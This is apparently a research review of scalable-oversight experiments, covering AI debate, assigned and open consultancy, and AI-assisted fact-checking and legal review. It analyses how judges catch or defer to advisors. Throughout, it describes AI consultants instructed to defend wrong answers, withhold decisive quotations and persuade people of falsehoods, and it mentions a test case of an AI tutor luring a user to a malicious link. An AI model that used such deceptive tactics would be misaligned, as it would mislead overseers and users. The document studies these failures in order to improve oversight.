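The models in these studies also had no training for the protocols. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation of their own debate experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Much of the interest in debate comes from the hope that training models to win debates would make them more truthful, which experiments with untrained debaters don't test directly. But training could also make oversight harder. Recchia and colleagues note that an AI trained to convince its overseer of whatever answer it chose would be a tougher test than the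 GPT-4 in their study.

Newer protocols ask overseers for different kinds of judgement. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used sandwiching to study how non-experts can specify a website for an AI to build. Their system breaks the task into small choices, so users don't have to assess a long document. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the finished specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation and 46% with no conversation. Another AI model played the users in the main experiment.

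Zhou and colleagues could test how much the users contributed by adding a control in which the user chooses at random or always answers "don't care", which the system allows. This user would take the place of the overseer who always defers. If the score stayed near 55%, most of the gain would come from how the system organises the work. If it fell sharply, the user's choices would matter.

Some evidence from debate is more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Judges who began with less confidence benefited more.

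This matters because the participants in Study 2 had a strong reason to favour one side before they began checking. The judges in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) started without a strong opinion, and the study did not test whether debate still works when judges have one. Recchia and colleagues propose testing this by showing people the model's own answer before applying the protocol. They also recommend comparing the result with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses. When they wrote their AAAI paper, they knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had done better with another protocol than with open consultancy.

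## Debate experiments and the consultant who argues for the wrong side half the time

Open consultancy, the comparison that Recchia and colleagues recommend, grew out of an older control in research on debate between AI systems. In that control, the experimenter decides which answer the AI must defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. Overseers therefore face an adversarial advisor in about half of their sessions, without knowing which ones.

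### Debate and assigned consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case an agent trained to win will do best by telling the truth.

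Part of the case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can do only a limited amount of work (polynomial time) can directly judge questions in the class NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. In an initial experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

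Experimenters need a baseline to test whether debate helps human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, introduced assigned consultancy as that baseline. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who must defend the answer the experimenter assigned.

Assigned consultancy has a built-in control for deference, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores only 50%. Accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2, as it does with any advisor that is right half the time, so a published consultancy score can be converted into *J*. For example, a score of 75% means a *J* of 0.5.

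A debate judge hears both sides and has no single piece of advice to accept or reject, so *h* and *r* are undefined. The accuracy scores for debate and assigned consultancy are still comparable, because a judge who always sided with the first speaker would also score 50%.

### Judges who could not read the story

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from reading both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about it. People who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with both arguments than without them. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about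 equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues used a longer exchange and a wider gap in knowledge between experts and judges. Their questions came from QuALITY, the test about long stories that Bowman and colleagues had also used. Debaters and consultants could read the whole story, but judges could read only the short quotations the experts chose to reveal. The software highlighted these quotations so judges could be sure they were genuine. Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, served as both experts and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

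| Experts | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human experts (*p* = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference with GPT-4. The comparison was not cleanly randomised, because the researchers introduced consultancy and the AI experts partway through the project, when a somewhat different group of people was taking part. They ran partial checks for the effect of this change in participants and kept their conclusion.

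Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so *r* was 0.60. The overall score of 74% implies an *h* of about 0.88 and a *J* of 0.48. The own-knowledge floor was close to zero, because the stories were fictional and most judges initially gave each answer a probability near 50%. So nearly all of this *J* must have come from the consultant's words and quotations.

GPT-4 was worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, for a *J* of 0.61. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges made up their minds once they caught the AI in a clumsy lie, whereas an honest AI could never fully remove their doubts.

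In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with better AI experts and more data. Their 21 judges, trained and selected from 30 recruits, made 953 judgements on 47 QuALITY questions. GPT-4-Turbo argued from the full story, which the judges could not see, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judges received no feedback after training. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate batch of questions.

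The consultancy score gives a *J* of 0.56, against a floor of about 0.20, so people were clearly detecting some of the consultant's errors. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every wrong judgement. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge had gone along with the consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence in only 14%. Most of these mistakes were therefore failed attempts to detect errors rather than pure deference.

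A consultant can hide evidence because the judge sees only the parts of the story that the consultant quotes. If none of the quotations contradict the consultant's answer, the judge can't tell whether the story has no contradicting passage or the consultant left one out. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

### Why better consultants made judges worse

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was by having the model write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

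The selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, which lowered *J*. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already argue well for right answers, so optimisation has more room to improve their deceptive arguments.

The judges in this part of the study were AI models. Evidence from people supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Judges in the New York study scored six points lower with human consultants than with the less skilled GPT-4, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

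### Judges with opinions of their own

Newer studies have moved from fictional stories to facts on which people may already have views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a three-round session with GPT-4o. The study collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

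The published breakdown allows *h* and *r* to be calculated. Consultants defended the right answer in 218 sessions, and the judges' final answers were right in about 183 of them, so *h* is 0.84. Consultants defended the wrong answer in 230 sessions, and the judges' final answers were right in about 86, so *r* is 0.37. That gives a *J* of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the judges' first answers alone. Consultants raised accuracy by 22 percentage points when they defended the right answer and lowered it by 24 when they defended the wrong one, so they influenced the judges heavily but produced no overall gain.

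Judges may still have noticed some of the consultant's errors. When the consultant disagreed with their first answer, they switched in 75% of cases where the consultant was right and 51% where it was wrong. If they had switched at the same rate in both cases, and had also abandoned an answer they shared with the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong, *J* would have fallen to about 0.06. They may have deferred enough to cancel out the gain from detecting errors, as can happen when people anchor on an AI's verdict. Another, simpler explanation for the difference in switching is that people are often more confident in their correct answers, and so harder to talk out of them.

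*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Among the 80 people in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their accuracy fell to 48.75%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

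The debate group started well below chance and ten points less accurate than the consultancy group, so its improvement looks more impressive than its final score. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about nine points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size. The extra benefit for judges who began with low confidence was not statistically significant either.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of persuasion, but its design amounts to a very large assigned consultancy. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions for money. A random fifth worked alone. The others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong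 answer. Participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a separate group of people working alone, who got 75.3% right.

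The table compares these results with the reading experiments. For most rows, the floor comes from people who answered alone or from the judges' first answers. A dash means the published figures do not give *h* and *r* separately.

| Consultant | *h* | *r* | *J* | Own-knowledge floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.61 | about 0 |
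| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | – | – | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (*Humans Correct Their Judgments*) | – | – | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Paid human persuaders (Liu and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

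*J* is well above the floor only in the first three rows, where judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story. Elsewhere, people who talked to a consultant sorted right answers from wrong ones no better than people could without one. (Liu and colleagues also report how often people chose the persuader's answer. On that measure, *J* for Claude is 0.43, still close to the floor.)

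Verified quotations are a plausible reason for the difference. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an expert defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. When they removed the quotations in a test with an AI judge, its accuracy fell. But the reading experiments also differed in their judges, who were trained or experienced and had almost no knowledge of their own to set aside by deferring.

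Participants in the quiz became harder to fool. Their acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers fell by only 0.5, too little to distinguish from no change. After participants stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer despite Claude's attempts to persuade them otherwise, their overall acceptance of its advice dropped from 73% to 61%. The early questions are therefore a better guide to *r* than the later ones, as with degraded advisors.

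### Hearing both sides without an exchange

Unlike a judge in consultancy, a judge in debate has the advantages of hearing a case for both answers and seeing the debaters respond to each other. To separate these two advantages, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added two more kinds of consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

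In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates one consultant per answer, in separate sessions, and the experimenter averages the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote, so the only difference from debate is the lack of rebuttal.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What it adds to the line above |
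|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, right half the time | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate session | Cancels a lean towards accepting or rejecting |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | Direct comparison |
| Debate | Both sides replying to each other | Rebuttal |

An example from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues shows why ensembling can help. Suppose a judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer a probability of 0.6. In single consultancy, this judge accepts both, scores 50% and has a *J* of zero. Averaging the two sessions gives the right answer a probability of (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 0.6, so the judge gets the question right. The judge believed the truthful consultant more, but its single-session verdicts didn't show this because it tended to accept whatever it was told. This tendency is common in AI judges.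 Before any training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues used agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Much of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to debate may therefore come from seeing arguments for both sides rather than from the exchange between debaters. Recchia and colleagues found tentative evidence consistent with this explanation: reading arguments for both options helped people on questions the model got wrong.

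Rebuttal mattered more when Arnesen and colleagues trained the AI to win. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to be more convincing did not, even when the judge saw both sides. The judge was an AI model trained on human judgements from the two earlier QuALITY studies, so people may not respond the same way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) isolates rebuttal in another way. In its "opening-only" debate, an AI judge sees one model's answer and a critic's first assessment of it, but none of the later speeches. This setup is closer to ordinary use than double consultancy, because the critic responds to an answer that a model has proposed.

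### A consultant who chooses its side

In a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, Roger argued that researchers should let the AI choose which answer to defend and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the best case for the truth is usually more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, the AI will learn to choose the truth, even if it would otherwise try to deceive. After training, the AI's choice is the final answer, so the human's ability to detect errors matters only during training, when it determines what the AI learns to say.

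Other researchers let the judge make the final decision, as Kenton and colleagues did with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Open consultancy then resembles everyday use of AI, where the typical overseer is one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

The drawback is that the deference baseline returns. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems. A judge who believed everything it wrote would therefore score above 90%, though they point out that believing everything is the same as having no oversight. The judges of human consultants in the New York study, with their *h* of 0.88 and *r* of 0.60, would score about 85% with a consultant that is right 90% of the time, which is lower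 than the 90% they would get by always accepting its side without reading the arguments.

Open consultancy also provides little evidence about errors the AI doesn't know it is making. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' work describes open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes rather than catch its mistakes, and is not surprised that the method does poorly when the consultant believes something false.

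### Whether half wrong is a fair test

Critics of assigned consultancy say it makes debate look too good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, argue that when debate beats it, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Roger thinks debate should have to beat open consultancy, which is simpler and may be more accurate, because nobody would choose to oversee a good model by making it argue for random answers.

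One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied to Roger that they had never meant the method for practical use. They wanted to measure how much information a judge gains from each form of supervision, and differences are hard to see when deferring to the model already scores 90%. The researcher also suggested that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the AI first chooses the answer it expects to win with and then defends it against the next most likely one.

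Khan objected to Roger's assumption that truth is more convincing. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. Where the false argument is more convincing, a deceptive AI that chooses its side will always argue for the wrong answer, while one that is assigned a side will still argue for the right answer half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs, but thought it was an empirical question when, and for which tasks, this starts to matter.

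Using equal numbers of right and wrong cases also means the experiment needs fewer judgements. Suppose judges have the *h* of 0.88 and *r* of 0.60 found with human consultants. With 100 judgements split evenly, the standard error of *J* is about 0.08. With 90 right cases and 10 wrong ones, it is about 0.16, and matching the precision of the even split would take between three and four times as many judgements.

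Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones that sound true, this training may reward sounding right. Assigned consultancy, in which the advisor must sometimes argue for a falsehood, shows how often judges would reward a falsehood if a model offered one.

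Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want to measure this incentive directly. Their "agent score difference" is the score an AI earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. They usually base the scores on the judge's stated probabilities. If the judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, and the AI earns one point for acceptance, it earns *h* on average for the truth and 1 − *r* for falsehoods. The difference is

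*h* − (1 − *r*) = *h* + *r* − 1 = *J*

The measure does not depend on how often the AI argues for each side, which they consider its main advantage, but *J* shares this property. They also argue that accuracy cannot fairly compare debate with consultancy. This is true of probability scores. But when verdicts are accept-or-reject and the consultant argues for the wrong side half the time, the difference is twice the accuracy minus 1 in both protocols, so accuracy ranks the protocols correctly.

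The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Assigned consultancy measures whether judges can tell a good argument from a bad one, but its score does not predict how well a judge would do with a real system, which is right more often and probably arouses less suspicion. An oversight experiment can include both kinds of consultancy and report *h* and *r* for each. If *r* is much lower in open consultancy, one likely reason is that judges defer more to an AI they believe is usually right.

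### Errors made to order

The other likely reason for a difference in *r* is that the errors are different. In assigned consultancy, the AI defends a wrong answer because it was told to, whereas in open consultancy it has usually made a mistake. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, like earlier debate experiments, assumes that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

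Several findings, including GPT-4's poor performance as a dishonest consultant, suggest that errors are easier to spot when a model is told to make them. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, and reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer and adjusting the instructions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* had to require each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the result stated in its title, although its questions were subjective and had no right answers.

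On the other hand, a sincerely mistaken AI has no reason to hide anything. Judges in the reading experiments failed mostly because a consultant withheld the decisive quotation. An honest consultant who had misread the story might produce it as soon as the judge asked. Deliberate errors could therefore be harder to detect than sincere ones, particularly if the consultant is skilled. Liu and colleagues also found that instructed deception can work well, with people choosing Claude's wrong answer 46% of the time.

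To compare the two kinds of error fairly, an experimenter must keep the question and the model the same. Models often answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, so an experimenter could collect such questions and divide the judges into three groups. The first would see the argument from an attempt in which the model made the mistake by itself. The second would see an argument for the same wrong answer from an attempt in which the model found the right answer and was then told to argue against it. The third would see a sincere argument for the right answer, to provide *h*.

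If judges rejected sincere and instructed errors equally often, experimenters could use instructed errors with more confidence, at least for that model and task. If judges rejected 60% of the instructed errors but only 40% of the sincere ones, assigned consultancy would overstate how well people catch the model's ordinary mistakes, and experimenters would need to collect real ones.

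## Recent studies of assisted oversight and the controls they lack

Most research on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges, according to *sampura research human ai complementarity for alignment*, a post by former Google DeepMind researchers who founded a nonprofit to study the subject. Three recent studies instead used people and compared those who had AI help with those who did not. They tested how people handle an AI's own mistakes rather than errors created for the experiment. None included a control advisor, but the published figures still show some of what one would have revealed.

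### Fact-checking with different amounts of help

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked quotations, explained what they implied for each claim in the sentence, and gave a verdict. It was right on 88% of all 1,918 sentences. Human help was most useful on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, because it was right on only about 60% of these, compared with 67% for raters working alone.

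Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth group worked alone. Jain and colleagues reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a rater who disagreed with a wrong verdict was right, and the accuracy figures also serve as *h* and *r*.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, fact-checker right (*h*) | Accuracy, fact-checker wrong (*r*) | *J* | Accuracy, fact-checker right 50% of the time |
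|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.33 | 66% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.43 | 72% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 0.31 | about 65% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | about 69% | about 59% | 0.28 | about 64% |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%, and the last row is an estimate from the regression results. The final column assumes that raters would keep the same habits with a worse fact-checker.

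Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did about 15 percentage points better when the fact-checker was right and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. Their *J* was no higher than the own-knowledge floor, the *J* of raters working alone. The verdict made them agree with the fact-checker more often but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

A simple form of deference would produce nearly the same result, even if no rater found a flaw in the reasoning. Suppose raters either know an answer or guess, and copy the fact-checker's verdict on about half of the sentences where they would have guessed. They would get 86% right where the fact-checker was right and 42% where it was wrong, compared with the actual 86% and 45%.

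Warnings and higher pay did not prevent this. All assisted raters read that the fact-checker could be wrong. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, judging 67% of them correctly. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict got only about 40% of those sentences right, based on the published regression coefficient.

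Jain and colleagues use unaided raters as a baseline for over-reliance but not for under-reliance. They count as under-reliance every mistake raters make when the fact-checker is right, including mistakes the raters would have made without it. By this definition, the unaided raters, who never saw the fact-checker, under-relied on it 28.7% of the time.

### Why quotations helped, and whether the benefit lasted

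Search results and quotations without a verdict were the only help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters given this help became better at checking facts for themselves. Their *J* of 0.43 does not mean that they caught the fact-checker's errors, because they had no verdict to accept or reject. Better fact-checking helps anyone overseeing Gemini, but measuring that benefit properly requires splitting the results by whether Gemini's sentence was accurate.

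Another possible explanation is that raters worked harder when they had more to read, since every form of help slowed them down. The experiment partly tests this because one group, much like a sham control, saw search results without the selected quotations. That group took the longest but scored only 68.7%. However, its score did not differ statistically significantly from that of the group with quotations.

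The benefit of quotations is also the best result of nine comparisons, with a *p*-value of 0.023. If the comparisons were independent and no form of help worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would be nearly one in five.

Later rounds give more reason for doubt. Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation condition with 264 people, many of them now more experienced, who scored 75.1%. Their majority votes on the difficult sentences, combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters' votes. But the unaided votes came from an earlier round, when raters had less practice. In a final round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, and quotations brought no significant improvement. Showing raters everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

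Jain and colleagues conclude that the most useful kind of help changes as raters improve. They acknowledge that practice may also explain much of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. Testing assisted and unaided raters at the same time, as in the final round, avoids this problem.

### Two outputs with opposite verdicts

One group saw two full outputs for each sentence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues compare this to a debate with one simultaneous turn. Neither output replies to the other, so the setup is closer to the double consultancy in the debate experiments.

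These raters scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below unaided raters. They did not over-rely on the fact-checker when it was wrong, but its correct outputs did not help them either. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the outputs.

This doesn't contradict the positive results with debate on QuALITY stories. Judges there couldn't read the text and depended on the debaters for quotations from it, whereas these raters could search the web. To find out whether raters ignored the outputs, an experimenter could give another group a sham pair of outputs, equally long and about the same subject but irrelevant to the claim. If both groups were equally accurate and worked for the same amount of time, the raters given the real pair had probably ignored it.

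The fact-checker's opposing outputs would also have worked very well as a random advisor. Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and kept an average of about 33 valid outputs. They measured its confidence as the share of valid outputs that agreed with the majority verdict. On the 280 difficult sentences, at least 38% of the valid outputs therefore supported the other verdict, or about a dozen per sentence.

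The fact-checker had already produced a right and a wrong output for every difficult sentence, without being instructed to deceive. The researchers could have measured *h* and *r* on the same sentences by showing each rater one of the two outputs at random.

### The AI's two most likely answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this research beyond fact-checking to graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of three people. The best rule for choosing between the two by their confidence scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. Only the people were right on 85 questions, and the rule chose their answer on only nine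 of these.

Xu and colleagues tested two forms of assistance on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. In the first form, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own. The second form, subtask delegation, split each question into smaller ones.

| Condition | Accuracy, AI right (46 questions) | Accuracy, AI wrong (76 questions) | Accuracy on all 122 | Expected accuracy, AI right 50% of the time |
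|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% | 31% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% | 43% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 28% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right (*p* = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (*p* = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. However, people did no worse with the wrong suggestions than without help, so they did not over-rely on the AI by Jain and colleagues' definition. Any useful advisor should help more when it is right, even if people examine every suggestion carefully.

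The difference between the two gains is uncertain. It is 12.1 points, about 1.7 times its standard error, and that standard error is too small. The published confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if every answer were independent, but three people answered each question, so the answers are not independent.

How often people adopted a suggestion is better evidence of deference. They did so 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If these rates are taken as *h* and 1 − *r*, then *h* is 0.77, *r* is 0.39 and *J* is 0.16. However, people who adopted a suggestion on the questions the AI got wrong were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, so "adopting" seems to mean accepting either suggestion. On yes-or-no questions the two suggestions include every possible answer, so nobody could reject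 both.

*J* also has to be compared with a floor. This requires knowing how often unaided people gave the suggested answer without having seen it, separately for right and wrong suggestions, and those figures are missing. On two-option questions they can be calculated from unaided accuracy, but many of these questions had more options, and an unaided person who answered incorrectly may have chosen a different wrong answer from the AI's. For the same reason, the accuracy expected with a random advisor is the average of the first two columns of the table, not (1 + *J*)/2.

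The unaided group is a doubtful baseline. Its members could use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. They also answered questions from the whole set, while Xu and colleagues recruited the assisted groups separately and gave them only the hardest questions. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to the three conditions and give everyone the same questions and the same access to other tools.

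A random advisor here would show two plausible suggestions in random order and include the right answer for a random half of the people who see each question. Xu and colleagues report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, sometimes when the second was correct. If the AI listed its preferred answer first, choosing it was often sensible. A random order would show how much of the first suggestion's influence came only from its position.

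### Why splitting by correctness is only part of a control

Splitting results by whether the AI was right provides part of the information that a control advisor would. If an unaided group answers the same questions, the split can show whether bad advice led people to replace right answers with wrong ones, as it did for the raters who saw a verdict.

The remaining confound is difficulty. Unaided people scored 24 points lower on the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. Subtracting unaided accuracy corrects for this difference in scores, but difficulty also affects how willing people are to take advice.

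Suppose someone working alone gets 80% of easy two-option questions right and 50% of hard ones. With an AI, this person copies its answer on 30% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and otherwise ignores it. If the AI is right on all the easy questions and wrong on all the hard ones, *h* is 0.86, *r* is 0.15 and *J* is 0.01. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions and the experimenter instead picks at random which ones the AI gets wrong, *J* is about 0.21. The floor is 0.30 in both cases.

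The split therefore makes this person look much more easily misled than they would be by errors on ordinary questions. It makes people who reject any answer to a hard-looking question look less easily misled than they would be, and without randomisation a researcher cannot tell which effect is larger.

### Giving people only the uncertain parts

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts and answered them itself. It sent people the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided people, whether the AI had been right or wrong.

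Xu and colleagues consider this consistent with a lower risk of over-reliance because, they say, people answered the parts without seeing the AI's answers. But they also describe an interface that displayed the AI's proposed answer to each part. More importantly, the model wrote the final answer, so the accuracy of that answer cannot show whether a person accepted or rejected anything, and *h* and *r* for the people are missing.

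The method's final answers to the 17 questions about deception were all wrong, though unaided people answered about half of the questions correctly. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The model divided this conversation into ten parts about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

On the other 105 questions, delegation scored 31%, compared with 25% for unaided people. Human judgement may have had little to do with the improvement, because GPT-5-mini alone scored about 30%. On the long-story questions, delegation did much better than unaided people even though the model passed on only 0.5% of the parts.

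The control needed here replaces the person instead of the advisor. An experimenter could rerun the process with random or blank answers in place of human ones, much like a user who always answers "don't care" in the website experiment by Zhou and colleagues. If the final accuracy stayed the same, the people would have contributed nothing measurable to it. This control would cost little because it needs no new participants.

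### Law students reviewing default judgments

A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied such cases in Los Angeles, brought by companies that buy old debts and sue to collect them. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

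Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each case met seven requirements. The assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cited quotations or tables that software had matched to the court files.

| | Average accuracy over the seven requirements |
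|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |
| Answering "satisfied" every time | 93.8% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, a reduction of about a quarter. They were only one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that Worledge and colleagues do not claim is significant.

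The last row shows that accuracy reveals little when defects are rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group involved a real defect, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored as well as the assisted students. The software also marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as "satisfied", so running out of time often produced a right answer.

The assisted students found 75 of the 89 defects, while unaided students found 67, so the assisted students were not just approving everything. False alarms fell from about 143 to about 76 with assistance, which accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. The assisted students were therefore better at separating defective cases from sound ones, but these figures don't show whether they could tell the assistant's good recommendations from its bad ones, because they could have achieved much of the improvement by deferring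 to it.

The assistant made about 104 wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them, but show the numbers for each requirement only in a chart and give no total for calculating *r*. They also found signs of over-reliance across the requirements, since unaided students were often right where the assistant misled others.

The assisted students' overall accuracy still puts some limits on *r* and *J*. If they caught 60% of the wrong recommendations, *h* would be 0.96 and *J* would be 0.56, and they would score about 78% with a random advisor. If they caught 80%, *J* would be 0.75 and they would score about 87%.

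Whether *J* exceeded the floor depends on a few cases. Because the overall gain was 5.3 points, *h* could have risen by at most about 6 points. *J* would therefore be lower than without the assistant if *r* were more than about 6 points below the unaided students' accuracy on the same 104 decisions. That is six or seven decisions, or about one for each requirement. The assistant could have raised accuracy substantially while leaving students no better, or slightly worse, at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

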